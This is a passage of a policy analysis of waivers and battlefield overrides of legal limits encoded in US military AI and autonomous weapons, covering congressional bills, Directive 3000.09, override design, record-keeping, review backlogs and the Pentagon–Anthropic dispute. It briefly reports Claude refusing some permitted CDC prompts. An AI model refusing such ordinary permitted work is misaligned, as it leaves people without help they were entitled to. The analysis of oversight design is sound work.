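None of these waivers suspends IHL. Section 1061 covers waivers of a Pentagon policy, while the Slotkin and Barrett texts would let the Secretary waive a prohibition that they themselves create. Neither text's waiver clause mentions IHL, so this conclusion rests on the scope of what the Secretary may waive, and on the general rule of international law that a state cannot use its own legislation to excuse a breach of a treaty. Using a weapon to deliberately attack and kill civilians would be illegal with or without a waiver.

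The Slotkin and Barrett waivers would remove human judgment, which is how a force normally applies much of that law. The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" is already flexible. Basumallik and colleagues cite Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that it does not require manual control. A person might assess the area and decide to deploy a weapon, which could then operate on its own. The appropriate level could presumably also vary with urgency. If so, the phrase often already covers emergencies, and a waiver would matter mainly when human judgment fell below even the level appropriate in an emergency.

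Some weapons would then seem unable to comply with IHL. An interceptor that shoots down missiles over open sea may need little judgment once switched on, but using a weapon that selects targets in a town requires a judgment about proportionality, which software cannot fully represent. If nobody makes that judgment before or during the attack, the Pentagon could still breach IHL, even though the waiver keeps it from breaching a US statute.

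The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the defense act for 2027 would require autonomous systems to comply with the law of armed conflict, treaties and rules of engagement, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The systems would also have to let people intervene and to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. Basumallik and colleagues note that the draft does not directly address the directive's waiver, so it is unclear whether the waiver would survive.

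### Whether the exceptions are too wide

Experts who spoke to Responsible Statecraft for *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI* disagreed about the exceptions in the Slotkin and Gillibrand bills. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association called them "very strict" because senior officials would have to give a credible explanation, but he conceded that a determined Pentagon would find a way around Congress. Roberto González, an anthropologist who studies military technology, thought the undefined word "appropriate" could make Slotkin's bill meaningless. He also doubted that requiring an under secretary's approval would restrain anyone, because one current under secretary strongly advocates military AI.

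González's second point applies to any waiver handled entirely within the department, because the officials who want the weapon and the official who grants the exception all answer to the same Secretary. Bayer's managers had a similar conflict of interest over the bypassed interlocks. At the Pentagon, having a senior official decide would not by itself remove the conflict.

John Ramming Chappell of the Center for Civilians in Conflict preferred to require a vote of Congress before the Pentagon could use such a weapon, as Gillibrand's special approval would. This gives the decision to people outside the department, and the ban stays in place if Congress does nothing, whereas with a notice the waiver would stand. But a vote is slow, even under expedited procedures, so it suits a new type of weapon better than a threat that appears overnight. It could not work for the commander under rocket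 fire, who has only minutes.

A congressional vote would not guarantee restraint either. Members of Congress may be as frightened as Pentagon officials at the start of a war, and an approval that lasts three years would outlast many emergencies.

### The order to revise the directive

Directive 3000.09 is policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote. On 5 June 2026, President Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, ordering Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the aim was to keep up with AI's "rapidly evolving capabilities" and ensure that the systems respect the chain of command. The directive had come up earlier that year in the Pentagon's dispute with the AI developer Anthropic.

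The deadline was 3 September. By late November there appeared to be no public report of a revised directive, so the Pentagon may have missed the deadline or finished the work without announcing it. The second is possible because the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without public disclosure, according to a Bloomberg report recounted in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. That doctrine envisages systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor them, and suggests that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. If the Pentagon has changed the directive, the defense act for 2024 requires it to brief the congressional committees within 30 days, so they should learn of the change even if the public does not.

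A revision could let more officials grant waivers, cut reviews so far that nobody needs a waiver, or change the definition of an autonomous weapon, which determines which systems need senior review. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions rather than replacing them. A narrower definition would reduce the number of waivers without making any weapon safer, just as a hospital can reduce emergency access by giving everyone wider ordinary access.

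For this reason, Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress consider writing all or part of the directive into law, perhaps keeping some power to waive it. If Congress chooses detailed rules, they suggest that the rules expire after one or two years, so that lawmakers have to revisit any that no longer fit the technology.

### The defense act for 2027

The act that might have settled these questions was still unfinished in late November 2026. The Senate Armed Services Committee completed its draft on 10 June. The draft's provisions on autonomous weapons and military AI largely follow a bill by two Democratic senators, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. Slotkin had expected the draft to include her own text. On 14 July the full Senate voted 50 to 46 to open debate, short of the 60 votes needed. Democrats objected to the level of spending and to the war with Iran, according to MeriTalk's *House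 Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

The House passed its version on 22 July, largely along party lines. The House committee's draft would require the Pentagon to update its policy on autonomous weapons within a year of the act becoming law, and to include procedures for identifying which commander or operator authorises, supervises and ends each use of force. The draft gives the Pentagon much longer than the president's 90 days, but specifies more of what the policy must contain.

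House and Senate staff began negotiating a joint text in September, although the Senate had not passed a bill. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described a floor vote as unlikely before December. On 28 November, Huber's *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?* (2026) described Congress as still negotiating the final version.

The Democrats won both chambers in the elections of 3 November and take control on 3 January 2027. Reed is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). If the outgoing Congress does not finish the act, he will be well placed to reintroduce his text.

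## Setting who may invoke an override, for what and for how long

The waivers in US law and in the bills of 2026 apply to a whole weapon for months or years. An override used in battle would often cover a single target and have to be invoked within minutes, so it needs its own terms. No military example of such an override is known, so the arguments for each option draw on the law and on related precedents from hospitals, industry and the military.

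### The trigger

A trigger is the condition that must hold before anyone may use the override. A force can list specific situations, such as "troops are taking fire from a listed site" or "recent imagery shows that the clinic has closed". Or it can leave the decision to the commander's judgment.

If the rules list the circumstances that justify an override, lawyers can check the list against the treaties before a war starts. The commander must also state a fact that someone else can verify, rather than just claim that the situation is urgent. But the people who write the list cannot foresee every circumstance, just as the programmers who left an exception out of the original limit could not.

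Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, objected to relying on exceptions in his talks with Anthropic over the terms for using Claude. *Pentagon’s chief tech officer says he clashed with AI company Anthropic* (WTOP News, 2026) reports that he raised one scenario after another and the company offered an exception for each. He decided that this could not work because he could not predict every use of AI for the next 20 years. A Pentagon official quoted in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) also rejected the approach, saying, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception."

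That is a reasonable complaint about a supplier's terms of use, which have to cover every task a model might do, but it is weaker for limits based on IHL. States have already written the exceptions that allow an attack on a hospital or a museum, and a commander has no others to use. A list can therefore cover the treaty-based limits. Judgment suits the policy margin better, because a force may relax its own policy for reasons nobody anticipated. When a commander claims a record is wrong, the software could accept any explanation but require the commander to say what is wrong with the entry and how they know.

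A force may still want an "other" entry for situations the listed triggers don't cover. If it is as easy to choose as the rest, tired staff will choose it out of habit, so those requests could go to an approver one level higher. Urgency should not be a trigger, because it affects how fast an approver must answer but doesn't make an attack lawful.

### The authority

The commander on the spot can decide in seconds and may see things that nobody else can, but has soldiers under fire and so has a strong interest in using the override. A higher headquarters is calmer and sees requests from the whole area, so it may notice that a neighbouring unit has reported the same launcher at a different building. However, it knows the scene only through what the unit sends, and its officers also want the operation to succeed.

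A headquarters can review only so many override requests a day. Lyngaas reports that General Michael Kurilla, who oversaw the 2025 US bombing campaign against Iran, described a system that could handle over 1,000 targets every 24 hours. If the software blocked 5% of 1,000 targets and half of those blocks led to override requests, one officer would need just over four hours to review the 25 requests at ten minutes each. If it blocked 20%, the 100 requests would take almost 17 hours, and the officers would probably start approving them unread.

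For a protected site, letting the commander one level above the requester decide seems a fair compromise, since that officer can answer within minutes but is usually not under fire. The 1999 Hague Protocol also places the decision fairly low in the chain of command for ordinary cultural property. For a policy limit, the headquarters that set it should decide, because otherwise a junior officer could undo its order.

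### The second person

A second approver can be another officer, a legal adviser with a veto, or a legal adviser whom the commander only has to consult.

Another officer is the easiest second approver to find and understands the tactical situation, but may be a subordinate who is reluctant to refuse. Requiring a second signature matters less than giving that officer evidence independent of the commander's report. Suppose commanders are wrong in 10 of every 100 requests. A second officer with a separate drone feed might catch eight of the ten errors, while one who reads only the commander's report might catch one and approve the other nine.

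A legal adviser with a veto is the strongest check on an unlawful strike, but the adviser may be hard to reach and may know little about the facts on the ground, such as which roof rockets were fired from. A veto also blurs responsibility. In US forces, military lawyers called judge advocates advise commanders, who remain responsible for targeting decisions. A commander who needs a lawyer's permission may come to treat it as the whole legal test and stop weighing the harm.

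Consultation leaves responsibility with the commander, but a determined commander can ignore the advice. As a compromise, an objection from the adviser could send the decision to the commander's superior, who would read the objection and whom the commander would have to persuade before the strike could go ahead. This seems best for treaty exceptions, while consultation is probably enough for the policy margin. Bans that nobody may suspend need no second approver, because the system should offer no override for them.

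The software should choose the second approver from a duty roster. If commanders could choose, they would learn who tends to say yes and pick those people. A refusal should stay attached to the request so that the next approver knows about it.

### The scope

An override can cover one action, one class of target or one area. An override for a single action fits the treaty exceptions, which depend on what is happening at a particular building. An override for a class, such as all medical sites, includes buildings that nobody has misused. One for an area may also include schools and mosques.

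Even "one action" needs a definition. If the approver agrees to a small guided weapon against the roof, the crew should not be able to use the same release for a bomb that destroys the building. The release should specify the object, the weapon and the estimate of civilian harm, and lapse if any of them changes. A second strike on the same building would need a new request, which delays the crew if the first strike misses. But the first strike may have changed the facts, for instance by driving the fighters away.

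An override with a wider scope is easier to defend when it lifts only policy restrictions that go beyond the law. A government that has spared a group of warehouses for diplomatic reasons can permit attacks on all of them at once when diplomacy fails, provided that each is a lawful target.

### Expiry and renewal

An override can last until someone switches the limit back on, as battleshort does, or it can expire automatically. Automatic expiry is safer because people under pressure forget to restore the limit. Commanders may object that the limit could return in the middle of a fight. An on-screen warning a few minutes before expiry would give them time to ask for a renewal.

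The right length for an override depends on how quickly the facts change. Suppose fighters stay on a roof for 30 minutes on average and are equally likely to leave at any moment. The chance that they are still there after *t* minutes is then e^(−*t*/30).

| Time since the last confirmed sighting | Chance that the fighters are still there |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 72% |
| 30 minutes | 37% |
| 1 hour | 14% |
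| 6 hours | Less than 1 in 100,000 |

Given these figures, an approval several hours old is almost no guide to who is on the roof now. A time limit on the approval is only a substitute for checking, and the commander still has to verify the target just before the strike.

Someone other than the officer who requested the override should decide whether to renew it, because that officer has already taken a position and may be reluctant to admit that the reason has gone. A second officer knows less about the fight and might simply agree, so a renewal should require new evidence, such as a sighting in the last ten minutes. Without that requirement, a short expiry only makes people renew the override more often.

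### When communications fail

Jamming or damage can cut a unit off from the person who must approve an override. If the override then stops working, troops may die because the system wrongly blocked an action. If the commander can instead decide alone, some commanders will be tempted to claim falsely that the link is broken, and an enemy could force decisions onto frightened junior officers by jamming their radios.

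A force could allow a narrower override when a unit loses its communications link. The software would itself test the link and, if it was down, accept the unit's second-in-command as the other approver. It would release only single strikes against a site from which the unit is taking fire. It would store the request and send it once the link returned. A unit that has been cut off for days also has an old copy of the no-strike list, so it will meet more false blocks and have fewer ways to identify them.

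### When the enemy provokes overrides

An enemy that knows what triggers an override can set one off deliberately. Fighters might fire two rockets from a clinic and leave, hoping that the response will kill patients and turn opinion against the side that responded. They might also imitate a launch electronically. A fixed list of triggers is easier to exploit than a commander's judgment, but keeping the list secret would help little because the legal conditions are public.

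Meeting a trigger should therefore only allow a request for an override. The approver still has to check whether the fighters are there, whether the troops could take cover or move, and whether the expected harm would be excessive. Headquarters has an advantage in checking because it can see when requests about three different clinics cite the same two rockets in one day.

### When one long suspension becomes many short ones

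A commander who cannot get a 72-hour suspension might ask for twelve six-hour suspensions instead, or 144 half-hour ones. Each request looks modest, and a different officer may approve each one.

The software could count override requests by area and type of site as well as by person, since a commander could have subordinates file them. After three requests in a day for the same kind of site in the same district, it could send the next one to a higher level of command with the earlier ones attached. It should not disable the override, because a unit may really be taking fire from four buildings.

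### When there are only seconds

If a decision must be made in five seconds, a second person can't usefully review it, and the first may only have time to press a button. A force has to settle such cases beforehand by writing the rule correctly. For example, a system that shoots down incoming missiles can have standing permission to fire under set conditions, so there is no block to override when those conditions are met.

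Michael's examples fit this approach. He said on a podcast that an automatic response to a missile in space carries little risk because the system would only target "something that's trying to get you". He said much the same about a laser that protects sleeping soldiers from drones. Both systems would destroy the weapon in flight, although debris or a misidentified aircraft could still kill civilians.

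Returning fire at a launcher on a clinic endangers the people inside. If a force can intercept the rockets or move its troops under cover, it gains minutes to decide whether to fire back.

### The supplier as approver

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic raised the possibility of an approver outside the military. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic*, describes court documents released on 30 June 2026, which include emails between Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, and Michael. Amodei wanted to rule out fully autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful uses".

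During these talks, Michael asked what would happen if missiles were flying towards the United States and Claude could help stop them. Accounts of Amodei's answer from the Pentagon's side differ. *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reports one official's account, and *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026) transcribes a podcast interview in which Michael later gave his own.

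| Account | Date of the exchange | Threat | Anthropic's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albergotti, citing people familiar with the administration | Early December 2025 | Hypersonic missiles | Check with Anthropic during the attack |
| The Philadelphia Inquirer, citing a defense official | January 2026 | An intercontinental ballistic missile | Call us and we'd work it out |
| WTOP News, quoting Michael in March | During three months of talks | A Chinese hypersonic missile, with 90 seconds to respond | An exception for that case |
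| CDR Salamander, quoting Michael in August | Not given | A Chinese hypersonic missile, with two minutes to respond | "Call me" |

Anthropic denied that Amodei told officials to ask permission, calling the story "patently false". A spokesman told Albergotti that every version of the company's proposed contract language would have allowed missile defence. AIChief quotes a court declaration in which Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, states that neither she nor any other employee ever said the company wanted to approve military operations.

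The call remains unproven. There appears to be no public recording, and none of the 20 people who Michael says heard it in the room has given a public account under their own name. Heck's denial is only as reliable as her knowledge of what each colleague said. The different dates and missiles may reflect faulty memories or more than one conversation. Michael's March account supports the company on one point, that it offered an exception for missile defence. The company may have done so after a clumsy first answer, in which case both stories would be partly true.

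The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists among the undisputed facts that Anthropic's limits on military use were purely contractual. The company could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used the model, so a call to the company could not have unlocked anything. An operator who used Claude against a missile without permission might have breached a contract, but the contract would not have stopped the interceptor.

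Users may be unable to override refusals that developers train into a model. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a US health agency. The agency had no override of its own and depended on Anthropic, which had to work with the government and other companies to fix the problem. *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Parloff, 2026), a live account of a July hearing, reports that a government lawyer cited this incident as an example of what the Pentagon feared in combat. He argued that any update could contain a new restriction that the company had not disclosed.

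In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon had unlawfully blacklisted Anthropic in retaliation for its criticism. She found no articulable basis to believe that the company would sabotage its model. A second designation, under another statute, still stands, according to The National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026).

A supplier has some merit as an approver because it is outside the chain of command and knows how its model fails. Amodei wrote to Michael in January that his proposed limits came from that knowledge and were not an attempt to second-guess military operations. But a company's duty manager would know nothing about the clinic, could not check the commander's claim and might not answer within two minutes. The company would also have its own contracts and reputation to protect.

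Neither side wanted this arrangement. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over his department, and Anthropic stated publicly that operational decisions belong to the military. The supplier's knowledge is more useful before a system reaches the troops, when the supplier can disclose every refusal it knows of, test the model on the intended tasks and state what the model cannot do reliably. The force can then decide who may lift each limit without calling the company.

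### The clinic, minute by minute

The fictional clinic shows how these terms could work together, using assumed times and numbers. Fighters are firing rockets from its roof at 40 soldiers, who have some cover. The clinic is open, with 12 patients and staff inside. The planners use a casualty factor of 0.25 for a small guided weapon, which gives three expected casualties, and 1.0 for a bomb that would collapse the building, which gives 12.

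| Assumed time | Step | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | Block | The commander enters the building as a target, and the system blocks the strike because of its medical code |
| 14:02 | Request | The commander selects "taking fire from a listed site" and attaches drone video |
| 14:08 | Second approval | A duty officer one level up confirms the launch point by radar. With no objection from the legal adviser, the officer approves one strike with the small weapon, after a warning and no later than 14:40 |
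| 14:10 | Warning | Troops tell the clinic by telephone and loudspeaker that the firing must stop by 14:20 |
| 14:22 | Warning ignored | More rockets leave the roof |
| 14:24 | Release | The commander checks the roof again and releases the strike, which destroys the launcher |
| 14:25 | Expiry | The approval is used up, and the block returns |
| 14:38 | Renewal request | The commander asks for a second strike in case the fighters come back |
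| 14:44 | Renewal refused | A different officer sees an empty roof and no rockets since 14:22, and refuses |

The strike comes 24 minutes after the block, and soldiers could die in that time. The warning takes up ten of those minutes. If the fire had left no time for a warning, the strike could have gone ahead soon after 14:08. The duty officer also had to judge that three expected casualties were not excessive relative to the danger to 40 soldiers, and another officer might reasonably have disagreed.

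The second check delayed the approval by six minutes. If the radar had placed the launcher on a warehouse next door, the duty officer would have refused approval, and the commander could have attacked the warehouse instead.

### The same afternoon with a 72-hour suspension

Now suppose that at 14:08 the duty officer switches off the medical codes for the whole district for 72 hours. The force attacks 1,000 targets a day, or 3,000 in that time. Assume that 5% of them, or 150, are in the district, and that the codes would have stopped six of those strikes.

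| Assumed hour | What the strike would hit | With single-action overrides | During the suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The clinic with rockets on its roof | One strike, after a warning | Goes ahead, with no prompt to warn |
| 9 | A former clinic that fighters now use as a base | Released after a check, and staff correct the record | Goes ahead, and the record stays wrong |
| 20 | The first clinic again, now without fighters | Refused | Goes ahead |
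| 31 | A working maternity clinic, because a planner mistyped a coordinate | The planner sees the block and corrects the mistake | Goes ahead |
| 44 | An ammunition store beside a clinic, with a bomb that would destroy both | Planners switch to a smaller weapon | Goes ahead with the larger bomb |
| 60 | An ambulance station that an old record lists as a vehicle depot | Refused after fresh imagery | Goes ahead |

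Four of the six strikes would probably be unlawful, or at least more destructive than necessary. The officer who approved the suspension had looked at only one building, and none of the planners set out to attack a medical site. Some planners may not even know about the suspension, because the software just stops showing them a block.

The suspension would also look better in a simple count of overrides, because it counts as one use, while the single-action system produces several requests.

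A force could reduce the damage by replacing the block with a warning that each planner has to acknowledge, though people soon learn to click through warnings. If the commander expects three days of fighting around the district's medical sites, it would be better to check the sites in advance. At 20 minutes per site, one analyst could check all eight in two hours and 40 minutes, remove the clinics that have closed and mark those full of patients.

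## Recording and reviewing each use

Reviewers can judge an override only from what the software and the people involved recorded about it. A usable record of the single strike on the fictional clinic with rockets on its roof would look like this.

| Field | Entry for the clinic | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Limit suspended | Medical code 43420, one building | Whether anyone may lawfully suspend it |
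| What the system showed | "Medical clinic", 12 people inside, three expected casualties | What the commander knew, and which warnings the commander dismissed |
| Reason, in free text | "Rockets from the roof, 40 soldiers in partial cover" | Whether the facts fit a treaty exception |
| Who approved | The commander and a duty officer, who confirmed the launch point by radar; no legal objection | Whether the second person had separate evidence |
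| Action taken | Warning at 14:10, one small guided weapon at 14:24 | Whether the strike stayed within the approval |
| Observed result | Launcher destroyed, casualties not yet known | How the estimate compares with the harm |
| Time the limit returned | 14:25 | Whether any other strike went through in the gap |

The second field should record what was on each person's screen, because one person may know something that another does not. Larry Lewis, an analyst of civilian casualties, told Defense Daily that in a comparison he made in 2011, drones were ten times more likely than manned aircraft to cause civilian casualties. In some of those cases, an operator or analyst knew that civilians were in the target area, but the commander who decided to fire never learned of it. A reviewer who saw only "civilians present: known" in the log would wrongly blame the commander.

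The software should also store how long each approver had the request open, because an approval that took four seconds is evidence that the approver didn't read it. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

US forces already have to keep some of this information. *DoDI 3000.17* (2023), the Pentagon's instruction on civilian harm, lists the minimum data that regional commands must keep about operations they have reviewed, including the date, place, units, weapons, target and estimated casualties. The list omits the on-screen warnings, the reason for dismissing them and the approver's name, so a force would have to add those fields for overrides.

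### Why the record should come before the strike

A commander's reason for a strike is more reliable if it is written down before firing, when the outcome cannot yet influence it. A commander whose strike killed 12 patients has a strong incentive to remember the rocket fire that prompted it as heavier than it was, and may sincerely come to believe it. The law judges an attack by what the commander could expect beforehand, so an earlier record is also better evidence of whether the attack was lawful.

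An early record also contains a prediction that reviewers can test. If commanders predicted three casualties in each of 20 strikes, or 60 in total, and the strikes caused 140, the estimates were too low, even if each one looked reasonable. Reviewers can also use the record to identify reckless strikes that happened to harm nobody, which few people would otherwise examine.

Writing takes time and troops may be under fire, so one typed or spoken sentence giving the reason would be enough before the strike. The software can fill in the codes, times and images. It should block the weapon's release until the reason is entered, and keep later additions separate from the original. A reviewer can then check a specific reason, such as "rockets from the roof", against the drone video. Free text does not guarantee useful reasons, however. Norwegian hospitals found that their override log was too large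 to audit and full of uninformative entries.

### How US forces review suspected strikes

The United States has no known procedure for reviewing overrides of encoded law. An override that went wrong would probably go through the existing channels for suspected violations and civilian harm.

US forces have a duty to report possible violations of the law of war. VanLandingham, a law professor and retired Air Force officer, traces the directive behind this duty to 1974, when the Pentagon reacted to atrocities by US troops in Vietnam, including the My Lai massacre. Units must send credible information about a possible violation up the chain of command. This system depends on each command correctly defining a reportable incident. In 2021 the DoD Inspector General, the Pentagon's internal watchdog, told US Central Command to update its definitions. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which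 audits federal agencies for Congress, found a similar problem at US Africa Command and warned that the command might not learn of every allegation. Reports can also stall on their way up, as they did after a 2019 US strike at Baghuz, Syria.

A civilian-harm assessment has a lower threshold. Under the 2023 instruction, a regional command must start one promptly when information suggests that its operations may have caused civilian casualties, unless an official orders an investigation instead. It works in stages:

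1. **Intake.** An assessment cell collects reports from troops, aid groups, the media and the public, and looks for the date, time and place.
2. **Initial review.** Staff compare the report with operational data. If they find no US operation that fits, they may recommend going no further.
3. **Assessment.** Staff decide whether US forces "more likely than not" caused the harm, estimate the number of dead and injured, and recommend changes.
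4. **Approval.** The commander or a designee accepts the report or sends it back.

If staff find credible evidence that a crime caused the harm, they must suspend the assessment, preserve the evidence and notify military criminal investigators.

An assessment establishes whether civilians were harmed, not whether the commander had good grounds to fire. The instruction says that a finding of harm does not in itself indicate a violation. An unjustified override that hurt nobody would never trigger an assessment, and because a single assessment can cover a series of operations, one override could easily be overlooked. A force would therefore need to review every override, whatever the result.

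Command investigations can examine the decision itself. Commanders use them for questions an assessment did not answer, for complex incidents, and for possible misconduct criminal investigators do not handle. Each service has its own rules for these investigations.

### Who is independent of the commander who fired

Independence from the officer who fired is easier to find than independence from the command running the campaign.

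| Reviewer | Independent of the officer who fired? | Independent of the command running the campaign? |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment staff | Yes, the instruction excludes anyone directly involved | No, their coordinator answers to its commander |
| Officer running a command investigation | Usually | Usually not, because a commander orders the investigation |
| Official who approves the findings | Usually, if senior enough | No |
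| Military criminal investigators | Yes | Mostly, but they need evidence of a crime |
| DoD Inspector General | Yes | Yes, though still inside the Pentagon |

The approving official is the weak point in the review process. The instruction requires reviewers to be objective and uninvolved, but its approval procedure does not require the same of the official who accepts or rejects their work. The regional commander, who can approve the findings or delegate that power, also remains ultimately accountable for the operation.

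Legal advisers could offset some of this, but they depend on the same leadership. The Intercept (2026) lists the firing of the military's top lawyers among the Pentagon's cuts to measures against civilian casualties. The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, a Pentagon office that Congress requires, has experts but little power over individual cases. According to Truthout's *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, the center's remaining staff may not investigate the strike on the school in Minab. Truthout also reports that Southern Command told Airwars, a British monitoring group, that the command lacked the infrastructure to handle the group's reports of civilian casualties.

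The department also decides which deaths to count. It acknowledged killing 153 civilians in 2025, a figure that excludes deaths from airstrikes on boats in the Caribbean and Pacific, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026).

The inspector general is the most independent reviewer in the table but examines programmes more often than single strikes. In May, the DoD Inspector General (2026) announced an evaluation of how Southern Command selects and attacks targets. The evaluation could reveal a pattern of bad overrides, though probably long after the first one.

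### What the inspector general found in 2026

The Pentagon adopted a plan in August 2022 to reduce civilian harm and respond to it better. The plan had 11 objectives and 133 actions, due by the end of September 2025. The DoD Inspector General (2026) reported on 13 May 2026 that the department had not fully met any of the objectives.

The work had been well under way in February 2025. The department had hired staff, set up the center, issued policies and begun building a data platform to store reports of civilian harm in a standard form. That month the acting policy chief and the Secretary of the Army each proposed eliminating or sharply reducing the center. The Army's proposal would also have scrapped the plan and the 2023 instruction. By April 2026 the defense secretary had still not announced a decision, but much of the programme had already stopped:

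- **Staff.** Commands lost or reassigned many of the people who worked on civilian harm, and the center lost large numbers of staff and leaders.
- **Data platform.** The Army stopped funding it, so the department did not receive it on 1 October 2025 as planned.
- **Steering committee.** The senior officials who oversaw the plan met seven times between December 2022 and December 2024. As of September 2025, they had not met again.

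Some of the problems had causes other than the cuts. The committee waited until December 2024 to settle which offices were responsible for which actions, and it had no reliable way to track progress. Early users found the data platform unusable. Only a few commands had practised running their assessment cells, and the Joint Staff had not set minimum standards for assessments, such as a standard list of questions. Policy officials also refused to let the inspector general's team observe a committee meeting or use the tracking tool.

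The inspector general concluded that the department "may not comply" with its own civilian-harm policy, which federal law requires. The inspector general recommended a plan to ensure compliance with the law, along with sample guidance and training for the commands.

Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, partially agreed but rejected the need for a compliance plan. He argued that the department already complied because it had designated a senior official for civilian casualties and the center still had full-time staff. The inspector general replied that the law also requires that official to oversee compliance with the policy and the center to carry out specific tasks. The inspector general has the stronger argument, because the official cannot oversee compliance without a working system to oversee. The Joint Staff said the department still met its legal duties and disputed several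 findings but, according to the inspector general, supplied no new evidence. Both recommendations remained unresolved.

A Pentagon spokesperson told Stars and Stripes (2026) that final decisions were pending and that the department remained committed to minimising civilian harm. At a House hearing that week, Army Secretary Dan Driscoll attributed some of the disruption to reorganisation. Adam Smith, the committee's senior Democrat, told him, "You are in violation of the law right now on civilian harm" (Military Times, *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*, 2026). Wes Bryant, the center's former chief of civilian-harm assessments, told The Intercept (2026) that what remained of it was "a shell on paper".

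The Pentagon may rebuild part of its civilian protection programme. *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (Fadel and Bowman, 2026) described a plan to raise the number of specialists from about two dozen to about 70. There had once been more than 150. As of the end of August, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had not approved the plan.

### When a backlog makes review a formality

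Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a force attacks 1,000 targets a day and its commanders override 25 blocks a day, or 175 a week. A full review takes six hours to read the record, watch the video, question the people involved and write a finding. Each reviewer has 30 hours a week for reviews.

| Reviewers | Full reviews per week | Backlog after four weeks | Time per override if staff must close them all |
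|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 175 | 0 | 6 hours |
| 10 | 50 | 500 | 1 hour 43 minutes |
| 2 | 10 | 660 | 21 minutes |
| 1 | 5 | 680 | 10 minutes |

If a reviewer needs at least an hour to find anything the commander did not write down, ten reviewers can fully review up to 50 overrides a week, or review up to 300 less thoroughly. Above 300, they can only check that someone has filled in the form. A single reviewer reaches that limit at 30 overrides a week. Central Command's civilian-harm team was already down to one person, who had other work.

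Delay makes review less effective, even if its quality stays the same. If ten reviewers each finish five cases a week and 500 cases are already waiting, a new override would wait ten weeks for review. A commander who used the override twice a week would use it 20 more times before learning the result of the first review.

Reviewers could instead give every record a 15-minute check and choose some for full review. For 175 overrides, the checks would take about 44 hours, leaving ten reviewers enough time for 42 full reviews, or 24%. If they chose all 42 at random, a commander who misused the override ten times would have a 94% chance of getting at least one full review. They would want to reserve some full reviews for cases with reported casualties, commanders who use the override often, and records with copied reasons. But they should still choose some at random, or commanders will learn which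 overrides never get a full review.

An AI program could reasonably gather the imagery and messages for a reviewer. The Intercept (2026) describes an assistant that reportedly cut the time needed to produce civilian assessments by 97% in an Army exercise. But it analysed data on where civilians were, which is a different task from judging a commander's decision, so the result is no reason to expect a similar saving in reviews.

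Reviewing each override would also compete with existing review work. Fadel and Bowman report that scores of incidents from the Iran war deserve at least an initial review, though many involve Israeli strikes, which Israel would review itself.

### What should follow an unjustified use

If an after-action review finds a false block, staff should correct the database. For an unjustified use, a force has several possible sanctions.

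| Sanction | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the power to invoke | A superior can impose it within hours, without proving misconduct | Requests must go to another officer, which costs time under fire |
| Discipline, such as a reprimand or removal from command | Affects a career, so officers take it seriously | The superiors who decide may have wanted the strike |
| Prosecution | Fits deliberate or reckless unlawful killing | Slow, and requires strong proof |
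| Automatic removal after a set number of unjustified uses | Does not depend on a superior's willingness to act | Treats frequent and rare users alike, and waits for reviews |

If someone shows poor judgement in using an override, the best first response seems to be removing their power to invoke it, because this protects civilians at once and does not label an honest mistake a crime. Prosecution should remain available for the worst cases, but it can fall on one person when others share the fault, as arguably happened at Vanderbilt.

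Automatically removing a commander's access to the override after three unjustified uses can single out the wrong people, because frequent users have more chances to reach the limit. An officer who is wrong 5% of the time and uses the override 40 times has a 32% chance of reaching three, while one who is wrong 30% of the time but uses it only five times has a 16% chance. A force could instead consider the share of an officer's uses that were unjustified, once there are enough uses to judge, with an immediate suspension for any serious case. Reviewers should not see the running count, because they may hesitate to call a third use unjustified if they know the result is automatic.

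### Whether fear of review makes commanders hesitate

A commander who expects an investigation may wait too long to use an override while soldiers are dying. The incentives favour waiting, because an override leaves a record with the commander's name on it, while a decision not to fire may leave none. Fadel and Bowman note that Hegseth has long complained that lawyers, bureaucrats and others hamper troops with restrictive rules. US nuclear operators' reluctance to depart from their licences in an emergency gives some support to the worry that commanders will hesitate.

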